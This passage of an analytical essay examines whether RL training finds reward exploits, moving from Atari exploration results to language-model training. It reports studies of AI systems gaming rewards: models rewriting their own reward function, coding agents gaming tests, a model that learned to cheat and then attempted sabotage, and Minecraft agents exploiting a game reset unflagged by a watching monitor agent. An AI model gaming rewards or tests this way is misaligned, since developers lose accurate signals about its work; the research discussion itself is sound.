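The middle-room bug also suggests that directed exploration shouldn't be treated as a thorough check for exploits. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' agent visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and Random Network Distillation later reached 20 or more. But the number of rooms visited is weak evidence of whether an agent has tried a particular jump in one of them while carrying a key. Earlier agents may never have tried that combination, or they may have used the bug without anyone noticing.

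Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that searches like theirs could help developers find bugs in games and simulators before release. Their search, when given game knowledge, visited an average of 238 rooms across the levels of Montezuma's Revenge. The treasure room curse was the only scoring bug they reported from the game, and nobody documented the one in the middle room for another seven years.

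## From missed rewards in games to a general claim about exploits

The Atari results suggest a general argument about badly designed rewards:

1. Undirected exploration mostly samples behaviour close to the current policy.
2. The most extreme exploits are far from the current policy.
3. Training with undirected exploration will therefore rarely find them.

Distance here means low probability under the current policy, so the first premise is true almost by definition, and the argument depends mostly on the second. The conclusion also needs two unstated assumptions, that the policy does not move towards an exploit during training and that exploits are few enough that the agent is unlikely to find one by chance.

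### How researchers chose the games

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall show that undirected exploration can fail, and they help explain why. We can't use them to estimate how often it fails, because researchers singled them out after it had failed on them.

The failure rate is lower across a broader set of games. When Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN on 60 Atari games, it failed on ten of them (17 percent), meaning it didn't score at least 50 percent better than a random player. Only three of those ten (Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall) were among their seven hard games with rare rewards. By the same measure, A3C failed on 15 games without a novelty bonus and on ten with one. These figures count missed scores, not missed exploits, and they aren't a base rate for reinforcement learning in general because Atari's designers made the games for people to play and enjoy.

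The choice of games also affects how useful directed exploration appears. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that researchers commonly tuned new methods on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested them only on other hard-exploration games. This favours novelty bonuses because it leaves out the easier games, where bonuses often lowered the score.

The known exploits are also a biased sample, because the list contains only exploits that somebody found. Easily found ones like the circling in CoastRunners are probably over-represented, which makes exploration look better than it usually is, whereas the hard games make it look worse. We can't estimate from either sample what share of exploits training misses.

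### Distance depends on probability

The number of steps in an exploit is a poor predictor of how soon an agent will find it. A policy that gets each of 1,000 actions right with probability 0.999 completes the sequence in 37 percent of episodes, while a policy that gives each of three necessary actions a probability of 0.001 completes the sequence once in a billion episodes.

The distance also changes during training. Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge had learned to fetch the key, the first door came within reach. Rewards along the way can similarly bring an exploit closer. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that tested something similar with language models. Researchers trained the models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward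 function, although nobody had trained them to do so.

They did this in less than 1 percent of cases, and the review cautions that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally. But a behaviour that looks rare to an evaluator can still occur many times during training. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 episodes, it will occur about 1,000 times in 10 million.

Training can also move an exploit further away. Suppose an agent would stumble on an exploit once in a million episodes at first, but this probability halves every 100,000 episodes as the policy settles into other habits. The expected number of discoveries, however long training lasts, is

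$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 10^{-6} \times 2^{-t/100{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

so the agent has only about a 13 percent chance of ever finding it. If the probability had stayed at one in a million, the agent would almost certainly have found the exploit within 10 million episodes.

### When the exploit is closer than the intended behaviour

The second premise is about extreme exploits, but many other exploits are easier to reach. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based worlds. In one world, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and receives a reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction. The training method samples four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that did better than the others.

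Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and they never sampled a policy that completed laps. A small entropy bonus made no difference, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models failed to explore because they were competent enough to find the nearest source of reward immediately and then stuck to it.

Their figures suggest that the small difference in reward was also a cause. The back-and-forth loop earned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models about 22 per episode, while a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task averaged 24. Even if the smaller models had discovered laps, they would have had little incentive to switch.

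In another environment, the agent can take a shortcut through a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The agents learned to use the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Exploring the safe route would not have changed this, because the shortcut earned more reward.

A third world, Island Navigation, is a clearer case of failed exploration, because the reward matches what the designers want. The agent has to reach a goal without walking into water, and it loses a point for every step. Most of the models learned to walk into the water because this ended the episode sooner than wandering. One run of the largest model found the goal and scored close to the maximum.

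Limited exploration can therefore keep an agent from finding a distant exploit while leaving it stuck in a nearby one. The nearby exploit may even offer some protection against more extreme ones, since an agent that spends every episode crossing the same arrow has little chance of discovering them.

### One exploit or a thousand

Even if every exploit is very distant, an agent may still find one if there are enough of them. Suppose an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each episode, and training lasts 10 million episodes. The chance that the agent finds it is

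$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^7} \approx 1 - e^{-0.01} \approx 1\%$$

Now suppose there are a thousand such exploits, each occurring independently of the others. The expected number of discoveries is ten, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{1000 \times 10^7} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 99.995\%$$

Training would probably miss any particular one of these exploits, but that doesn't mean it would miss all of them.

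The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, a standard Atari run of 50 million steps contains only 50,000 episodes, which lowers the chance of finding at least one of the thousand exploits to about 5 percent. Nobody knows how many exploits a typical task contains. Researchers have documented two bugs in Montezuma's Revenge that allow endless scoring, but there may be more.

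The exploits are also unlikely to be independent. Let q be the chance that an episode contains at least one of them. If the thousand exploits never occur in the same episode, q is one in a million, and the agent is almost certain to find one. If they always occur together, q is one in a billion, and the agent's chance of finding one is back to 1 percent.

Exploits that share an obstacle fall between these extremes. Suppose all thousand are behind a door that the agent opens once in 100 million episodes, and that each then has a 10 percent chance of occurring. Each exploit still has a one-in-a-billion chance per episode, and the expected number of discoveries is ten. But the agent has only about a 10 percent chance of opening the door during training, and if it does, it will find around a hundred exploits at once. The two bugs in Montezuma's Revenge share such an obstacle, because Joe has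 to get the key and leave the first room before he can reach either.

Our uncertainty about the probabilities matters too. Suppose it is equally likely that every exploit occurs once in 500 million episodes and that none can occur at all. The average probability of each is still one in a billion per episode, but the chance of finding at least one is only about 50 percent. If we have misjudged how difficult one exploit is to find, we have probably misjudged the others in the same direction.

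Finding an exploit once may not be enough for the agent to learn it. In the independent case, almost all of the ten discoveries would be different exploits. If the agent had to find the same one twice before adopting it, its chance of learning at least one would fall from near certainty to about 5 percent. But an agent that generalises well might become more likely to try other exploits after finding the first.

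### Extreme solutions

One reason to accept the second premise is edge instantiation, an idea the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for. The Alignment Forum article *Edge instantiation* describes it as the hypothesis that, for most goals we might try to write down, the highest-scoring solution is a "weird extreme".

Its main example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that filling the universe with molecular smiley faces would maximise this goal. A quantity M of material can make M/m faces of size m, so a system that maximises the number of faces will make each one as small as it can. The article credits Stuart Russell with the general point that a system that maximises some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

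If designers forbid one extreme solution, the highest-scoring one left may also be extreme. In the article's example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the room. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other agents to carry the water.

A solution can be extreme and still be easy for a learner to reach. Suppose a design has nine settings between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. The best designs have every setting close to 1, and a randomly chosen design has all nine above 0.9 only once in a billion tries. But an agent that redraws one setting at a time and keeps any improvement needs only about 90 tries, because raising any one setting raises the score. If the score stayed at zero until all nine settings were above 0.9, the agent would have no improvements to follow, and its chance of success would again be one in a billion per try. The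 second premise therefore holds only if extreme exploits are like the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, with no reward on the way to them.

The article describes the problem as much less severe for less advanced agents. An agent that can search only a narrow range of solutions may behave as intended, then choose an extreme one once it can search more widely. Go-Explore fits this pattern, as it used the treasure room curse in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level. A trained policy may not behave like such a search, however.

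### Rewards the agent never experienced

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training doesn't force an agent to pursue high reward it has never encountered. Turner's example is a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration, a textbook algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the ones before it, would eventually send the agent to take the drug. Real agents don't learn from every possible situation. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so guarantees of reaching the best policy don't apply.

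That part of the argument closely matches the Atari evidence, but Turner's main claim is about motivation. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts away trash, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and collecting trash. The robot may later learn that the button delivers reward, but its past training gives it no particular reason to want to press the button. By contrast, an agent that has never found the treasure room curse doesn't know that the curse can be exploited.

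Turner's main claim also concerns agents that would rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. An agent that collects endless gems in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't necessarily have this preference, because it may only have learned to collect gems. The essay therefore doesn't imply that agents will avoid exploiting a game's scoring bugs.

Exploration still matters to Turner's position. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would make the robot more likely to press it again. Turner's answer is for the designers to keep this exploit away from the robot until it can understand what pressing the button would do.

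One reply in the essay's comments is that exploration may not be the obstacle. Rewards are imperfect, so ordinary training already includes cases where an agent can complete the task without earning reward, or earn reward without completing the task. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward in those cases, and training will favour it. Another reply is that an agent that plans with a learned model of the world could predict a large reward at the end of a maze and go there without ever having collected it.

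Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of this kind, but the disagreement extends beyond those methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Yudkowsky's hypothesis is about where the best solution lies, while Turner's argument is about whether training produces an agent that looks for it. Both could be right about an agent that learns only from its own attempts. They conflict if training produces an agent that searches for high-scoring plans by itself, because that agent could find an extreme solution that its earlier behaviour never came close to.

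### More capable agents

If better agents reach more distant exploits, they should exploit flawed rewards more often. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) with nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and separately measured how well the agents did on the true goal.

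Larger agents did worse on the true goal under five of the nine rewards. In four of these cases, performance fell suddenly as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the goal was to keep journeys short, but agents were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller agents let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger agents kept it waiting on the ramp indefinitely. Suppose merging slows all 11 cars to 25 miles per hour, while keeping one car stationary lets the other ten drive at 30. Keeping that car on the ramp raises the average speed from 25 to about 27, but its journey never ends.

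Longer training could have a similar effect. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving but penalised jerky movement too lightly. The agents' performance on the true goal improved at first, then fell as training continued. Another flawed reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and earned more points in the game, so this flaw was generally harmless. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the beginning of the level while the game continued.

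Undirected exploration was enough to find several serious exploits, since all the agents used it. The results are weaker evidence that the smaller agents missed exploits because they were too distant to find. Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which depends on both what its network can represent and what it happens to try. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, and the detail of the agent's actions and observations, but did not compare exploration methods. Stopping a car is also a simple action that a small agent could easily have tried, but it may have been unable to learn when stopping would increase its reward.

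Tests on language models in 2026 had mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, models exploited a flawed reward only above a certain size. The measured exploitation rate was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. It compares how well an agent's program does on tests the agent can see and on hidden tests, and treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Agents with better general knowledge had smaller gaps, though even the best had one. The gap may partly measure ability, because nearly all the agents passed the visible tests and the weaker ones did worse on the hidden tests. An agent that tries to write a good program and fails can produce the same gap as one that games the tests.

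*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It compares two related models on the same tasks and finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more extensive reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. We would expect this result if training strengthens exploits already within a model's reach, but it doesn't show how many others were too distant for the model to find during training.

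## When the agent starts with knowledge: language models

The Atari agents began with random network weights, so their first games were little better than random button presses. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of text, so it already gives a fairly high probability to sensible plans, working code and tricks that people have written about. Behaviour that an untrained policy would be extremely unlikely to produce may therefore appear in the model's first batch of attempts.

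### What a better starting policy changes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It is a policy in the same sense as before. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Suppose a task requires one exact sequence of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A policy that chose tokens uniformly at random would write it with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.97 writes it with a probability of

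$$0.97^{200} \approx 0.0023$$

or about once in 440 attempts. Both policies explore in the same undirected way, by sampling from their own probabilities. Only the starting point has changed.

The reward for a language model is often as sparse as in Montezuma's Revenge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running tests on code. A response thousands of tokens long can receive only a single reward, at the end.

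### When every attempt in a group fails

A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and compares them with each other. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σᵣ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The Atari agents had the same difficulty when all their episodes earned the same reward.

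If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

A group of 16 attempts has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one success if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, a 15 percent chance if the probability is 0.01, and a 1.6 percent chance if it is 0.001. At 0.001, a group would need about 693 attempts to have an even chance of containing a success.

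A lone success in a group of 16 has a strong effect, because its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. Training on other problems can also help, because all the problems train the same network. Learning better algebra from easier problems may raise the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns a reward, any training method may need exponentially many reward checks in the worst case to improve significantly on the base model (the model before reinforcement learning).

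*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of intermediate rewards. A model with 1.7 billion parameters initially had about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a particular movie quote. Training with a sparse reward failed, but a denser reward raised the rate to nearly 50 percent. About 8 percent of groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success at the start, so the sparse reward may have failed partly because the model learned too little from rare successes, as A2C did with the first key.

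### Whether training finds what the base model could not

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the base model already produces, it should make the model more reliable without extending what it can do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

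Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on maths, programming and visual problems. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

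In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent at k = 1, while pass@256 fell. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 80 percent and zero. The average with one attempt rises from 6 to 40 percent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 percent to 50 percent.

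When k is large, a model can succeed by guessing. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On an easier benchmark of school maths, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

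Six training algorithms gave similar results, and raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k only slightly. The base model still overtook the trained one. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that such studies had stopped training too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported gains even on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

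Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found weaknesses in the evidence on both sides. Yang re-tested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, in which the trained model leads early and later falls behind, and that result did not hold after correcting for the number of models tested.

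Limits on response length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6 percent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 percent for a trained version. When Yang raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters, including the ProRL model, did fall behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Yang found no clear evidence that two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind in up to 128 attempts.

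ProRL's gains on other tasks may still be real, since Yang's new problems were all in maths. But longer training did not prevent a loss of coverage in maths.

Yang then trained four versions of a small maths model with GRPO and tested each with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

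Training affects individual problems very differently, which the average does not show. ProRL's base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Yang found that training helped most hard problems, and that the later losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of solvable problems on which the model settled on the same wrong answer. The model had occasionally solved these problems before training, but afterwards it usually failed even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

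### New solutions from familiar parts

According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), the field had largely settled on "sharpening" as the explanation by November 2026, meaning that training makes a model choose its best existing solutions more often. In support of this view, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-maths problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for recalling facts. Trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the base models did with 16 or 32, but the gap had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts.

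*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the changes can be very small. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4 percent of the time. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent alone.

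The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4 percent. However, making the base model favour its own most likely responses did not reproduce the gain on AIME. The trained model made a few choices that the base model would rarely have made at those points.

Other work reports a wider range of solutions after training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not yet been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper suggests that sharpening appears when the model has already been trained on those solutions. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. The trained model's best result in two attempts was better than the base model's best in 16.

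Neither result is conclusive, because 16 or 32 attempts may be too few. Yang's models still outperformed their base model at 32 attempts but fell behind at around 200.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views by arguing that training strengthens steps the model can already perform, which it can then combine into chains it could not produce before. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, each of which the base model gets right half the time. The model completes the chain about once in 10¹² attempts, too rarely to appear at any practical value of k. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model completes the chain in about 1.5 percent of attempts.

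This requires shorter problems that reward the steps. Craftax gave PPO such rewards, but Montezuma's Revenge gave none on the route to the first key.

### Demonstrations and novelty bonuses again

The remedies from Atari have counterparts for language models. Cai and colleagues give a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it rarely or never solves. In each of three rounds, they give it worked solutions from a teacher model for about 20 of these problems, then continue with ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The gain doesn't show that the model could have discovered those solutions by itself, because the teacher's solutions helped it reach some of its successes, as the human demonstration did for Salimans and Chen's agent.

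*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) adapted Random Network Distillation to language models, using the model's internal activity as input in place of the game screen. Adding the exploration bonus directly to the training reward made responses more varied, but the model did worse on tests of general knowledge. The reward for solving maths problems did not measure general knowledge, so it could not correct this decline.

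Separating the two jobs, as Go-Explore does, solved the problem. One model explores with the bonus, a filter keeps short, correct solutions, and a second model learns from up to 500 of them before training on correctness alone. With the same training budget, this method beat a strong version of GRPO both with one attempt per problem and with 64.

The explorer earns the bonus only for correct answers, because otherwise it could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus therefore can't distinguish between them. It helps a model find a second way to solve a problem but doesn't directly help it find the first. The bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, rewarded the agent for reaching the rope even when it had never touched the key.

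### Language models on Montezuma's Revenge

An agent can know a game's goal and still fail to reach it. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the seven hard Atari games with rare rewards. The model received no training on the games. At each decision, they gave it four recent screens and a list of actions, and it had to choose an action to "beat the game".

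GPT-4o scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, −158 on Pitfall and −1,000 on Private Eye. It correctly described what to do, such as fetching the key or jumping over the pit, but it couldn't time its movements. In Venture, it failed to identify which object it controlled and scored zero. It did better in Freeway, where a simple plan was enough. It identified that it had to move up the screen and scored 21, compared with 8 for a Rainbow agent after 250,000 steps of training.

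Sasso and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. GPT-4o had the right order of stages on the way to the key but a very low chance of completing each one, and the chance of reaching the key is the product of those chances. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Knowledge also doesn't guarantee systematic exploration. Sasso and colleagues put several older language models in a grid of 25 squares with a hidden reward. The models often returned to squares they had already searched, even when instructed to use their record of past positions. A PPO agent with memory eventually learned the task.

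Another approach leaves the movements to a conventional learner. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a language model, a planner and a value-based agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers specified four useful locations and whether the player's character has the key, which already divided the long route into shorter ones. The task ends at the door, after at most 400 points, so it doesn't test whether a language model could plan the use of keys across a whole level.

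### Four agents in Minecraft

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026), Faldor, Singh and Raileanu gave four agents from Google DeepMind the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon in a newly generated world. This involves 13 main steps that depend on each other, from gathering the first materials to finding a buried portal and destroying the crystals that heal the dragon. The agents, which didn't have to control every movement, finished in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

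The agents did this by planning, writing short programs to control their characters, reading the results and writing new programs. They did not learn it through policy-gradient exploration during the run. They ran 2,783 programs and kept shared notes and reusable code. A software library handled basic actions such as digging or walking to a point, so the agents avoided most of the fine control that GPT-4o had failed at.

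One agent estimated the portal's location instead of searching for it at random. In Minecraft, a thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest portal. The agent threw one from each of two places, recorded their directions and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room. One such calculation could replace a huge number of random walks like those Mhammedi and Cohan's search relied on.

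The agents still went through a lot of trial and error. They died 605 times, and 22 percent of their programs ended in an error. They took about 21 hours to work out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon's health, and how to reach them. But unlike a mistake in the Blind Cliffwalk, a death did not erase progress. The team's buildings, chests and notes survived, and teammates could often recover lost items.

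Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model already knew a lot about Minecraft. The library also gave the agent information about objects hidden behind rock and the dragon's internal state, the game was set to Easy, and the paper describes only one run. The run therefore shows that an agent can carry out a very long plan without having to discover it by random variation, but not how the same agent would explore a game that nobody had written about.

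### Exploits the model has read about

Prior knowledge can also make unwanted behaviour easier to find. The treasure room curse was on a public list of Atari secrets before Go-Explore found it. An agent that starts with random weights could not use that list, but a language model may have been trained on it.

Researchers at Anthropic studied the effect of such knowledge in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on documents describing them or by including hints in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were open to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to show other unwanted behaviour that the researchers had not trained,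 including attempts at sabotage.

Before training began, the researchers in this experiment made the model much more likely to reach and trigger an exploit, the first two factors in the earlier product of reaching, triggering and keeping one. The result is good evidence that policy-gradient training will keep an exploit once the model tries it, but little evidence of how long a model without that knowledge would have taken to find one.

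Judging by GRPO's advantage formula, hard tasks are especially likely to reinforce cheating. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 cheats successfully and all the honest attempts fail. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9. On an easier task where 13 honest attempts also succeed, it gets only about 0.38, so the push towards cheating is about ten times as strong on the hard task. If the model hadn't cheated on the hard task, all 16 attempts would have failed and it would have learned nothing from them.

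An exploit that works on many problems is also easier to find than a solution to one of them, because each problem provides more chances to find it. Suppose training makes about a million attempts, spread evenly over 2,000 problems, so that each problem gets about 500. If a solution to one problem has a probability of one in 100,000 per attempt, training has only about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. A way of cheating that is equally improbable but works on every problem would occur about ten times. If the model had read about it and tried it once in a thousand attempts, it would occur about a thousand times. This advantage doesn't depend on there being many separate exploits.

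For the same reason, low pass@k scores on individual problems are weak evidence that a model won't find a general exploit. With 256 attempts per problem, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would appear on only about 0.26 percent of problems.

Text can't directly provide an exploit that nobody has documented, such as the middle-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge before 2026. But an agent that can inspect its environment and reason about it may be able to find a flaw without reading about it or stumbling on it. In Minecraft, the agents examined the dragon's internal state and worked out that it sometimes got stuck. All four then jumped into the void within six minutes of each other so that the game would unload the empty area and reset the dragon. Human players also die deliberately as a shortcut home. A fifth agent watching for exploits reported none. The Minecraft agents planned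 their deaths, whereas Joe learned to die deliberately in Montezuma's Revenge through training on reward.
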